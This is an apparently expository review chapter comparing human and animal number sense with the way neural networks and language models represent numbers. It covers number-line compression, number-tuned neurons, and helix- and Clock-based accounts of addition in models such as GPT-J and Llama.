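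When people mark the position of a number on a line, young children and people with little schooling tend to space the numbers logarithmically, and schooling shifts the marks towards even spacing. But the marks may reflect what people have learned about lines and numerals as well as their sense of quantity. Recordings from neurons tuned to number are more direct evidence of that sense.

The distance effect can arise without a blurred mental number line. Shultz and colleagues built a tiny network whose two inputs were the values of the two digits, and trained its six connection weights on all 72 ordered pairs of different digits from 1 to 9. It learned to compute roughly a multiple of the difference between the inputs. A second stage accumulated this output until it reached a threshold, and the number of cycles stood for response time. The network showed distance and ratio effects without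 a logarithm or noise. Since it works on differences, it should take about as long to compare 1 with 2 as 8 with 9, so the size effect is better evidence than the distance effect for a number line that is compressed or becomes more blurred as numbers grow.

### A number line in hidden states

Researchers can inspect a language model's number line directly. It has no equivalent of the blur in human number sense. The same prompt produces the same internal state each time, apart from rounding, so closeness on the line does not by itself make the model likely to compare two numbers wrongly.

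Shah, Marupudi and colleagues (2023), in *Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models*, looked for the distance, size and ratio effects in six small models, including BERT, GPT-2 and T5. They recorded the models' states for the numbers one to nine, written as digits and as words, and measured the similarity of each pair of states by the cosine of the angle between them. They assumed that people would take longer to compare two numbers whose states were more similar. A straight line relating similarity to distance explained 95% of the variation on average. The fits for the ratio and size effects explained 79% and 65%, and the size fit was much better for digits than for words.

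These fits look stronger than they are. Before fitting the line for distance, Shah and colleagues averaged the pairs at each distance, which left eight points and hid the differences between pairs. For size, they averaged the pairs with the same smaller number. When the smaller number is 1, the larger can be anything from 2 to 9, but when it is 8, the larger can only be 9. Pairs with larger numbers are therefore closer together on average, so an evenly spaced number line would also show a "size effect" on this measure.

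Hu and colleagues used the same measures to study how the representation of a number changes with its use. In BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, the distance and ratio effects fitted almost perfectly for digits in quantity, comparison, ordering and arithmetic sentences. The size effect was stable in BERT but changed with the sentence in Qwen2.5-Math. It appeared when the number completed "a number bigger than two is" or "the number after two is", but not when it completed the matching sentences with "lower than" or "before". It also depended on whether the number was an operand or a result. The order of the numbers thus changed less across tasks than their spacing did. If people use a single magnitude scale for different tasks, Qwen2.5-Math's representation of magnitude is less consistent than theirs.

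Larger numbers make it easier to see whether a scale is compressed. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the numbers 1 to 20 and on 40 numbers around each of 100, 1,000 and further powers of ten. They gave each model a few examples of a number copied after an equals sign, followed by a new number to copy, and recorded the model's internal state at the last equals sign. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which did not use the numbers' values, to find the direction along which these states varied most. They treated each state's position along that direction as its place on a number line.

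They measured the order of the numbers with a rank correlation, where 1 means perfect order. They measured the spacing with an index that compares successive gaps between the groups. An index of 10 means that each gap is ten times the one before, as on a linear scale. An index of 1 means equal gaps, as on a logarithmic scale, and lower values mean even stronger compression. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random letter strings of the same lengths as the numbers.

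| Model | Order, numbers | Spacing, numbers | Order, letters | Spacing, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 1.21 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.93 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

In five of the six models, the numbers lie in order on a roughly logarithmic or more compressed line, which AlQuabeh and colleagues compare with the human mental number line. But in Pythia and Mistral, the letter strings, which have length but no magnitude, also lie in order and look compressed. The length of a numeral is itself a rough logarithmic scale, because 10, 100 and 1,000 have two, three and four digits. A model that represented only the length of numerals would therefore seem to have a compressed number line.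 However, the main direction accounted for more of the variation in numbers than in letters (44% against 22% in Mistral, for instance), so length is probably not the whole explanation.

The result also depends on the method. When AlQuabeh and colleagues used partial least squares, which finds a direction that predicts the numbers themselves, the spacing index rose to between 1.15 and 14.87. Mistral went from almost exactly logarithmic to roughly linear, though at a different layer. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) bases the claim in its title on linear probes. A probe trained to predict a number tends to find an evenly spaced scale if the states allow one, while a probe trained to predict the number's logarithm tends to find a logarithmic scale. Both can succeed on the same states, which contain thousands of values.

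Cacioli measured the distances between whole states, which avoided having to choose a direction. The study placed each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in five sentences and tested Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. At every layer in the upper half of both models, differences in the logarithm predicted the distances better than plain differences did. At the best layers of Llama, logarithmic differences explained 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for plain differences. The number of digits explained 8% to 15% of the variation on its own, compared with 55% to 63% for the logarithm, which answers part of the objection about length. However, the measure would give similar results for any smooth compression, so it doesn't show that the scale is exactly logarithmic.

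Spelling also affects these distances. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) reports that the similarity of two numbers in language models mixes numerical distance with edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one string into the other. For example, 199 is closer to 200 in value but closer to 109 in edit distance. Telling the model that the numbers were integers reduced the influence of spelling without removing it.

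### Compression from the frequency of numbers

Small numbers are much more common in text than large ones. A system with limited resolution should devote most of it to the most common values, and if the frequency of n is proportional to 1/n, the best scale is logarithmic. Perception researchers call this efficient coding and use it to explain Weber's law in animals.

Cacioli counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in 500,000 web documents. Their frequency fell roughly as 1/n^0.77, so 10 was about six times as common as 100. This is close enough to 1/n for the theory to predict approximately logarithmic compression. But the evidence shows only that skewed text and compressed states occur together. Showing that the skew causes the compression would require training models on text with a different distribution of numbers and checking whether the spacing of numbers in their states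 changed.

Frequency could also have a cruder effect, making the states of rare tokens resemble one another simply because the tokens are rare. Cacioli tested this with 26 nouns about as common as the 26 numbers. The distances between the nouns followed their meanings and hardly followed their frequency, which makes this explanation unlikely.

If efficient coding is right, people and models could develop similar scales for a similar reason, even though they learn from different things. Animals encounter small groups of objects more often than large ones, whereas a model is trained on numerals that people chose to write. Those numerals may reflect human number sense, since people round large numbers and seldom need to mention one like 847. A compressed scale in a model is therefore weak evidence of anything like perception.

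### Magnitudes that the answers do not follow

Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found a distance effect in GPT-3's answers. They asked whether one number was greater or less than another, and measured how much of the probability on "yes" and "no" went to the right answer. GPT-3 was too certain when they asked directly, so they first assigned the numbers to x and y. Its confidence in the right answer then rose with the distance between the numbers. It also rose with the difference in size between animals, but it did not rise with the distance between letters of the alphabet, and it fell with the distance between months. This suggests that the effect is related to size and does not arise for every ordered list.

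Cacioli's results show that a Weber fraction alone may reveal little about how a model compares quantities. Llama 3 8B Instruct, choosing between expressions such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", had a Weber fraction of 0.20, well within the human range, though the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 0.36. But its accuracy rose much less with the ratio between the quantities than a person's would. It was right 75% of the time when the larger quantity exceeded the smaller by only 5%, and 89% of the time when it was three times as large. On the logarithmic model above, a person with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would score about 57% on the first comparison and almost 100% on the second.

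Mistral had the same kind of compressed scale, but even with plain digits it scored 50% on questions such as which is larger, 47 or 83, because it kept choosing the same position. Cacioli also shifted Llama's internal states along a direction that tracked magnitude. At layer 5, this changed the probability of its answer by 2.8 percentage points, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, it had little more effect than random shifts. The direction came from only 26 numbers in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so the model might well use another direction there, but the experiment gave no clear evidence that its answers depended on the logarithmic pattern at that layer.

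The gap is wider when two numbers are in different notations. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models compared numbers in the same notation perfectly, but scored between 50% and 70% across notations. A linear probe on their internal states picked the larger number in 93% to 99% of cases. Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B almost always answered with the second number, regardless of the values.

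Yuchi and colleagues also trained probes to read out each number's logarithm. In Mistral, the typical error was about 2.3% on their artificial questions and 19% on scientific papers. Comparing two numbers by these decoded values was no better than chance when the numbers were within about 15% of each other. A probe trained directly on which number was larger did better, so the model's states at the end of the question seem to contain some result of a comparison as well as two rough magnitudes.

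The probe had learned from many labelled comparisons, while each model had seen one example in its prompt, so the probe's higher accuracy doesn't show that the models had the answer and couldn't express it. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the task, average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%, which closed most of the gap. Adding the probe's error to the training objective raised the average to 95%, though Llama 3.1 8B became slightly worse. Better internal comparisons probably help a model to answer, but Yuchi and colleagues did not change the internal states while a model was answering, so their results don't show which states it uses.

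### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m, a person can convert one of them and then compare 110 with 120. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested whether models do something equivalent. They used Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion, on lengths and masses in metric and imperial units. They measured the difficulty of each comparison by its margin, the logarithm of the ratio between the two quantities:

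margin = log(110) − log(1.2) + log(0.01) − log(1) ≈ −0.04

The last two terms are the sizes of a centimetre and a metre in metres. The value is negative because 1.2 m is longer, and small because the lengths are close. In every model, accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as the margin neared zero. This looks like the ratio effect in people, and it could arise if the model places both lengths on a compressed number line.

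The errors point to a different cause, the model's use of two crude cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. When 110 cm is compared with 1.2 m, the larger numeral favours the first length and the larger unit favours the second. When 3 m is compared with 2 cm, both favour the first. Sasaki and colleagues tried to predict how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one answer over the other on metric lengths. For close comparisons, how far apart the two lengths were explained only 2% of the variation in its preferences, while the two cues explained 76%. The cues tend to conflict in close comparisons, so a model that adds them up will produce something like a ratio effect without placing either length on a common scale.

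Sasaki and colleagues then looked for parts of the model's state that corresponded to the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units, and replaced them with the corresponding parts from other prompts. At every layer they reported, the answer matched the new differences more often than it did when they replaced parts fitted to the two converted lengths. Replacing the length parts still worked better than chance, so the lengths were also present to some extent. The model may thus combine crude cues with a rough conversion, but Sasaki and colleagues do not claim to have identified its exact computation.

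These results concern models that answer immediately. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a version that writes out its reasoning first, often converted the units explicitly, sometimes in both directions. On easy pairs, it sometimes skipped the conversion and wrote only that one quantity was much larger than the other.

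## Neurons tuned to number in brains and in artificial networks

Recordings from single brain cells show that some respond most strongly to one particular number of items. The shape of that response differs between a logarithmic number line with constant blur and a linear one whose blur grows with the number, so these recordings can distinguish the two accounts, which comparison data can hardly do. Researchers have also looked for counterparts of these cells in image-recognition networks and in language models.

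### Monkeys that match dots

In *Representation of the Quantity of Visual Items in the Primate Prefrontal Cortex*, Nieder, Freedman and Miller (2002) trained two monkeys to judge whether two displays contained the same number of dots. A monkey saw one to five dots for 0.8 seconds, waited a second, and then saw another display. It had to release a lever if the numbers matched and keep holding it if they did not. Nonmatching displays had one dot more or fewer. Guessing would have been correct 50% of the time.

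More dots usually also mean more dark area, more edge and tighter spacing, so a monkey might succeed without any sense of number. The difficulty is that these cues cannot all be held constant together. For n dots of equal size, the total circumference C and the total area A are related by

C = 2√(πnA)

Four equal dots have twice the total circumference of one dot with the same total area, and a quarter of the total area of one dot with the same total circumference. The researchers therefore used seven kinds of control display, including ones with equal area, equal circumference, fixed spacing or mixed shapes. The monkeys had trained only on the standard dots but did about as well on the controls.

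While the monkeys worked, the researchers recorded from 352 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps hold information in mind. During the first display, the firing of 131 of them varied with the number of dots. Each fired most for one preferred number and progressively less for numbers further away, which gives a bell-shaped tuning curve. For example, a neuron that preferred three would fire less for two and four. The type of display affected the firing of only 22 of the 131.

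Only 16 of 222 neurons in area 7a of the parietal lobe were selective for number, which is surprising given that the parietal lobes are central to Dehaene's magnitude code. Other recordings fit his theory better. *Neuronal correlates of a visual "sense of number" (2013)* reports neurons tuned to number in the monkey prefrontal cortex and in another parietal area, the ventral intraparietal sulcus, where the number signal appeared earlier than in the prefrontal cortex. The monkeys had not been trained with numbers, so the matching task can't have created the tuning.

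### Why the curves widen

Neurons that prefer larger numbers have wider tuning curves. To find out why, Nieder and Miller (2003), in *Coding of Cognitive Magnitude*, replotted the prefrontal data on several scales. Suppose a neuron's firing follows a bell curve with a fixed width w on a logarithmic scale:

f(n) = exp( −(ln n − ln p)² / 2w² )

Here p is the preferred number. If w is 0.34, firing drops to half its peak when the number is p multiplied or divided by about 1.5. For a neuron that prefers 2, this happens at about 1.3 and 3, and for one that prefers 4, at about 2.7 and 6. On a linear scale, the curve for 4 is twice as wide as the curve for 2, and both fall more gradually towards larger numbers.

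On the linear account, the curves would also widen, but they would stay symmetrical on a linear scale. The recorded curves were lopsided on that scale and close to symmetrical on a logarithmic one. Nieder and Miller fitted a symmetrical bell curve to them on four scales. During the first display, the fit (where 1 is perfect) was 0.72 on the linear scale, 0.83 on a square-root scale, 0.86 on a cube-root scale and 0.89 on the logarithmic scale. The width of the curves was also roughly constant on the logarithmic scale, and the monkeys' choices were lopsided in the same way.

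This is good evidence that the neurons use a compressed scale, but weaker evidence that the scale is exactly logarithmic, because a cube-root scale fit almost as well and the experiment covered only the numbers one to five.

Some neurons respond to number without preferring a particular one. In *Monotonic Coding of Numerosity in Macaque Lateral Intraparietal Area*, Roitman, Brannon and Platt (2007) found parietal neurons whose activity either rose or fell as the number of items increased from 2 to 32. They suggest that these neurons provide the input that gives other neurons a preference for a specific number, such as four. Because a brain can contain both kinds of tuning, researchers comparing an artificial network with the brain have more than one neural code for number to consider.

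### Single cells in human patients

In *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*, Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) recorded from nine neurosurgical patients while they did simple additions and subtractions. The patients had electrodes, implanted for medical reasons, in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. The numbers they added or subtracted ranged from one to five and appeared as either dots or numerals.

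Of 585 neurons, 16% were tuned to the number of dots and 3% to numerals, while chance would produce about 1%. Only six neurons were tuned to both, and four of those preferred the same number in both forms. As numbers got further from a neuron's preferred number, its firing fell gradually for dots but abruptly for numerals. When the researchers trained a classifier to identify the number from the neurons' firing, it was right in 66% of trials with dots and 39% with numerals, where guessing would give 20%. Its mistakes were mostly near misses with dots, but not with numerals.

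Separate neurons for dots and numerals fit the triple-code model, which represents digits and magnitudes separately. But people show a distance effect even when they compare digits, and these numeral neurons showed little of it. Perhaps the effect arises in the parietal lobes, where this study had no electrodes. The sample of neurons tuned to numerals was also small, at only 16.

After monkeys learned to pair shapes with numbers of dots, some of their prefrontal neurons responded most to the same number whether it appeared as dots or as a shape, according to *Semantic Associations between Signs and Numerical Categories in the Prefrontal Cortex*. One neuron, for instance, responded most to two dots and to the shape that stood for two.

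The human brain also seems to represent small and large numbers differently. In *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2023) asked 17 patients whether a briefly flashed group of zero to nine dots was odd or even. Of the 801 neurons they recorded, 121 were selective for number alone. Neurons that preferred zero to three had narrow tuning curves of about equal width, and other numbers pushed their firing below its resting rate. Neurons that preferred four or more did not show this suppression, and tuning curves became steadily wider as the preferred number rose from about four or five.

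The patients' errors and response times also began to rise at around four dots. The researchers concluded that the brain uses different mechanisms for small and large quantities. The boundary fell between three and four when they compared firing patterns, and between four and five when they used a classifier. This doesn't match the monkey data neatly, because the monkeys' curves already widened within the range from one to five. The studies differ in species, brain region and task, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the mismatch.

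### Units tuned to number in image networks

Researchers can control everything an artificial network has seen, so they can use one to study where number tuning comes from. In 2012, Ivilin Stoianov and Marco Zorzi trained a network to model images with different numbers of objects, without number labels, and its internal states showed the distance and ratio effects. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder studied a network trained only to recognize objects in photographs and found units tuned to the number of dots.

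In 2021, Kim and colleagues reported number-tuned units in untrained networks, whose connections still had their random starting values. They traced the tuning to chance combinations of inputs whose activity rises with number and inputs whose activity falls. If one input rises over small numbers and another falls over large ones, a unit that adds them is most active in between. If tuning can arise this way, it doesn't need number-specific learning, and a brain might have it from birth.

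Some units that appear tuned to number may be artifacts of how researchers select them. A test with a 1% false-positive rate will pass about 400 units in a layer of 40,000 even if none of them responds to number. If researchers then group the units by the number they respond to most and average their curves, the average will peak at that number even if the data are pure noise. Brain recordings have the same problem, which the 2018 patient study addressed by comparing the average curve with random curves and checking that neurons kept the same preferred number across different parts of the data. The tuned units in untrained networks may show that wiring alone is enough for number tuning, or that the test for tuning is too easy to pass. Testing the selected units on new images would help distinguish these explanations.

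The other objection is that a network might respond to total area, edge length or density instead of number, as the monkeys might have. Wang and Varma (2026) addressed this in *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* with six sets of images, in which each image showed one to nine items. One set kept the total area constant and another kept the total circumference constant. Others mixed shapes and areas, and the last used clip art and similar pictures from the internet.

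They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to sort 1.28 million photographs into 1,000 categories, and tested it after each of the 90 training passes. For each pair of numbers, they measured how similar the network's internal states were just before its final layer. They assumed that less similar states would correspond to faster human judgments, as Shah and colleagues did for language models.

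The effects were absent early in training and appeared later. The distance and ratio effects became strong on most image sets but were weak on the pictures from the internet. The size effect was weak, and weakest when the researchers held the total area or circumference constant. This weak size effect is the less human-like part of the result, because the size effect is better evidence for a compressed number line than the distance effect is.

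Wang and Varma suggest that people may acquire a mental number line from ordinary visual experience, without an inborn sense of number. They also compare the network's improvement with children's improvement at comparing numbers as they age. A power function, which describes many human learning curves, fitted the growth of the distance and ratio effects fairly well. This fit is weak evidence that the network and children develop in the same way, because many learning systems improve quickly at first and slowly later.

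These results are compatible with the reports of tuning in untrained networks, because Wang and Varma measured the similarity of whole internal states, while Kim and colleagues looked at selected units. An untrained network could contain tuned units that have little influence on its overall state.

### An audit of 17 language models

Language models receive numerals instead of dots, so area and circumference can't confound the results, but the choice of which units to analyze still can. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) checked how much such choices affect reported parallels between language models and brains. They tested 17 open models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For number, they gave each model the sentence "The number is n" for every n from 1 to 40 and recorded the activations of its MLP neurons at the number's token.

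Every model had neurons strongly tuned to number. The best neuron in each model was chosen on some of the data and tested on the rest, where the correlation between its activity and the number ranged from 0.68 to 0.98 across models. But ranking neurons by this linear correlation turned up only neurons whose activity rose or fell steadily with the number, and none with bell-shaped tuning in any model.

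The ranking makes that outcome almost inevitable. A neuron whose activity peaks halfway, between 20 and 21, and falls off equally on both sides has a linear correlation of exactly zero with the numbers from 1 to 40. It would come last in the ranking however precisely it was tuned. Wu and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve that can bend:

activity ≈ a + bn + cn²

They ranked neurons by how well this curve predicted activity for numbers left out of the fit. A neuron counted as bell-shaped if the curve had a peak between 5 and 36 and explained at least 15 percentage points more of the variation than a straight line. By this criterion, every model had hundreds or thousands of bell-shaped neurons, but their share among the 30 best-tuned neurons varied widely between model families.

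Wu and colleagues also checked whether bell-shaped neurons had similar tuning curves for digits ("17") and words ("seventeen"). They correlated the two curves for each neuron and averaged the results:

| Family | Models | Bell-shaped share of the top 30 | Digit–word correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 4 | 17–43% | 0.64–0.69 |
| Phi | 2 | 13–27% | 0.59–0.68 |
| Mistral | 2 | 17–40% | 0.60–0.70 |
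| Gemma | 2 | 0–23% | 0.51–0.69 |
| Qwen | 7 | 0–10% | 0.01–0.64 |

In the Llama, Phi and Mistral families, the correlations were 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for randomly chosen neurons. The gap was large in the Phi models and modest in Ministral-8B, one of the two Mistral models. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that peaked near 18 had almost identical curves for digits and words, with a correlation of 0.96. Wu and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond partly to magnitude, not just to particular tokens, and that this is less true of Qwen's neurons.

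Even random neurons had fairly similar curves for digits and words, so some of the agreement has little to do with tuning. Digits and words also share patterns other than size. For example, a neuron that responded to all the teens would peak around 16 and have a similar curve for words, since the English words from thirteen to nineteen end in "-teen".

Wu and colleagues' audit also required a peak between 5 and 36, whereas the monkeys saw only one to five dots. A quadratic curve fits narrow peaks poorly, so the criterion may have missed neurons that respond to just a few neighbouring numbers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the exact shares depend on these cut-offs, but the finding that a linear ranking hides bell-shaped neurons does not depend on them.

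There is a theoretical reason to expect steady tuning, which Wu and colleagues derive from efficient coding. Suppose a model holds each number n at a position φ(n) on a line of fixed length and reads positions with constant precision. Two neighbouring numbers are then easier to tell apart where φ rises steeply. If training rewards telling numbers apart in proportion to their frequency p(n), the best slope is

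φ′(n) ∝ p(n)

The best position for n, φ(n), is the share of all number occurrences that are n or smaller, so it always rises with n. If the frequency p(n) is proportional to 1/n, φ is logarithmic. With the 1/n^0.77 that Cacioli found in web text, φ would grow roughly as n^0.23, which is slightly less compressed. The derivation concerns a single position on a line, but a model can spread the same information over many neurons, some with bell-shaped tuning curves, and the models follow the prediction only in part.

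### From tuning to use

A tuned neuron carries information about number, but the system may not use that neuron's signal. The monkeys' mistakes provide some evidence that their brains do use it. When the monkeys made mistakes, neurons fired for their preferred number at 85% of the usual rate during the first display and 72% during the delay, and the firing looked more like the firing for a neighbouring number. This links the neurons to the monkeys' choices, but inattention might cause both the weaker firing and the mistakes.

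The audit does not establish such a link for number in language models, because Wu and colleagues recorded the number neurons without changing them. They did change the activity of neurons selective for other concepts, such as Paris. Forcing the most selective neuron to stay active made the text worse without steering it towards the concept, but adding a pattern across the whole residual stream did steer it. If number works the same way, the neuron with the cleanest tuning curve may be a poor guide to how the model handles number.

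Ablation links the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues traced in Llama 3 8B more directly to the model's answers. Those that respond to a range of results are also tuned to number. They may overlap only a little with the neurons that Wu and colleagues recorded, because in that study the model read a number it did not need to calculate with. A direct test would be to ablate the neurons that peak near 18 and see whether the model gets worse at comparing or adding numbers near 18 but not near 35.

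## Periodic number codes and addition by rotation

A neuron that responds to 7, 17, 27 and 37 but not to the numbers in between has periodic tuning, rather than steady or bell-shaped tuning. Its activity identifies a number's last digit but gives almost no information about the number's size. Language models contain many repeating patterns of this kind, and some researchers think models use them to add, much as one adds hours on a clock face.

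### Numbers on circles

A Fourier feature is a component of a number's internal code that repeats with a fixed period T. It places each number a on a circle at the angle

angle = 360° × a / T

The number 7 lies at 252° on the circle of period 10, and so do 17 and 27, because every extra ten adds a full turn. The position gives only the last digit, while a position on the circle of period 100 gives the last two. Numbers ending in 2 and 7 share a position on the circle of period 5, and the circle of period 2 has only two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd.

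To add two numbers, one can add their angles and drop any full turns. For 27+48:

| Circle | 27 | 48 | Sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |
| Period 5 | 144° | 216° | 360° = 0° | Ends in 0 or 5 |
| Period 10 | 252° | 288° | 540° = 180° | Ends in 5 |
| Period 100 | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | Ends in 75 |

The numbers 74 and 75 are only 3.6° apart on the circle of period 100, so if a model used that circle alone, a small error would lead to a wrong answer. They are 36° apart on the circle of period 10 and opposite each other on the circle of period 2. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in a small transformer. On a single circle, the neighbours of the right answer score nearly as high as the answer itself, so the network adds on several circles at once.

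Suppose a model scores each candidate on each of the four circles by the cosine of its angular distance from the sum, then adds the four scores. The correct answer, 75, scores 4. Answers that are wrong by ten, 65 and 85, score about 3.8, while 74 scores only about 1.1. The number 175 also scores 4, because it has the same position as 75 on every circle. To tell 75 from 175, the model needs a circle with a longer period or an ordinary number line, which combines with a circle to make a helix.

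### The helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for this shape in three open models with six to eight billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%. They studied GPT-J most closely because its neurons are easier to interpret.

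They recorded GPT-J's internal states for the numbers 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves and measures the strength of each. Strong waves appear as spikes, and here the spikes were at periods 2, 5 and 10. (The spike at 2 disappeared when they added the number 361, so the method is somewhat fragile.) Below 100, the states also varied along a nearly straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled the state for a number a as

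h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [ a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100) ]

The matrix C, fitted to the data, turns these nine values into a full internal state. Period 100 was chosen partly because its wave was strong and partly because people write numbers in base ten.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they used activation patching. For example, one could run 12+48, replace the state at 12 with the helix's description of 27, and measure how much the logit of 75 rises. They compared this with patching in the actual state, and with a nine-value summary from principal component analysis. They repeated the test on five other tasks:

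| Task | Actual state | Helix | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

On addition, the helix recovered most of the effect of the actual state. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the good fit does not come merely from having nine adjustable values. Removing the helix's dimensions from the state hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state. On the last three tasks, however, the helix did worse than the principal components. This is surprising for the last task, where the model only has to repeat a. GPT-J's code for numbers evidently contains something besides the helix that these tasks use.

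### The Clock algorithm

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm, which combines the operands by rotation. GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. For 27+48, the steps would be:

1. The first layer puts 27 and 48 on helices at their own tokens.
2. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for 75, with some help from attention heads.
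4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few late attention heads read this helix and raise the logit of 75.

The evidence for steps 2 to 4 comes from patching at the last token. Twenty of the 448 attention heads accounted for 84% of the total attention head effect. Eleven of these copied the operands, five wrote the answer and four did some of both. Eleven of the 28 MLPs accounted for 95% of the total MLP effect. At some layers, the nine values of the helix for a + b described the last token's state better than 27 principal components did. At layer 19, the neurons changed from reading mainly the operands to reading mainly the sum.

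GPT-J's mistakes are consistent with a periodic number code. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were ten too low and 27.9% were ten too high. A person who forgets to carry can also get an answer that is ten too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected this explanation for GPT-J because such answers were no more common when the units added up to ten or more. They found that GPT-J's logits tend to repeat every ten numbers, which makes 65 and 85 likely wrong answers when the correct answer is 75.

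They also tested why a model would not simply add along its number line. Adding positions on GPT-J's line gave the right answer in fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% right. The line is very nearly straight, but small irregularities are enough to shift an answer to a neighbouring number.

The rotation itself remains unobserved. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the identity

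cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

which requires multiplying a value from one operand by a value from the other. They could not find where GPT-J does this. They showed that two helices go into the middle layers and that a helix for the sum comes out. The evidence was weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, which may use other methods as well. They present the Clock as an alternative to the rule-following neurons of Nikankin and colleagues, though a neuron that reads a circle of period 10 and one that follows a rule about last digits could be the same neuron.

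### Clocks and pizzas in small networks

The Clock algorithm comes from work on small transformers that learned only modular addition, in which the result starts again from zero at some number n. On a 12-hour clock, for instance, 8 + 6 gives 2. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues described how a one-layer transformer solved such problems by combining angles. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues named this method the Clock and reported that some networks used a different one, the Pizza. If the two numbers lie at angles x and y, the methods compute

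Clock: ( cos(x + y), sin(x + y) )

Pizza: ( cos x + cos y, sin x + sin y )

The Pizza algorithm adds the two points instead of their angles, which needs no multiplication. Their vector sum has a direction halfway between them. On the circle of period 10, 27 and 48 lie at 252° and 288°, so their vector sum is at 270°. Later steps double this to 540°, which is the same as 180° and again gives the digit 5. But the vector sum gets shorter as the two points move apart. For 27+42 the points are opposite each other and their vector sum is zero, so the network has to rely on its other circles.

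Zhong and colleagues took this as evidence that networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention in one published Clock network and one published Pizza network. In both, the inputs for each circle formed the flat disc that the Pizza formula predicts, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. Both networks also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had considered the distinguishing feature of a Pizza network. After training many more networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

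*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also finds one method behind both types, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, remainders can jointly identify a number. For example, an odd number that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5 must end in 7.

These results weaken the case that GPT-J adds by rotation. The main evidence for the Clock in GPT-J is a helix for the sum in the middle layers, and a network that starts with the Pizza step and then doubles the angle would produce one too. But the results come from networks that learned a single task from scratch, so they do not settle how GPT-J adds.

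### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model computed 8 + 6 = 14 with its ordinary addition mechanism and then converted 14 to February. Although language models represent the months on a circle of period 12, Llama did not find the answer by rotating August six steps around that circle.

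Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching between the two kinds of problem. When they copied the relevant part of the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered February about as often as it answers such questions correctly on its own. Copying in the other direction made it answer an ordinary sum with 14. This also raised the probability of 114, which suggests that the state encoded the last two digits but not the hundreds. Even when the model gave the wrong month, as it did for "twenty months after October", the copied state still produced the right sum, in this case 30, 63% of the time.

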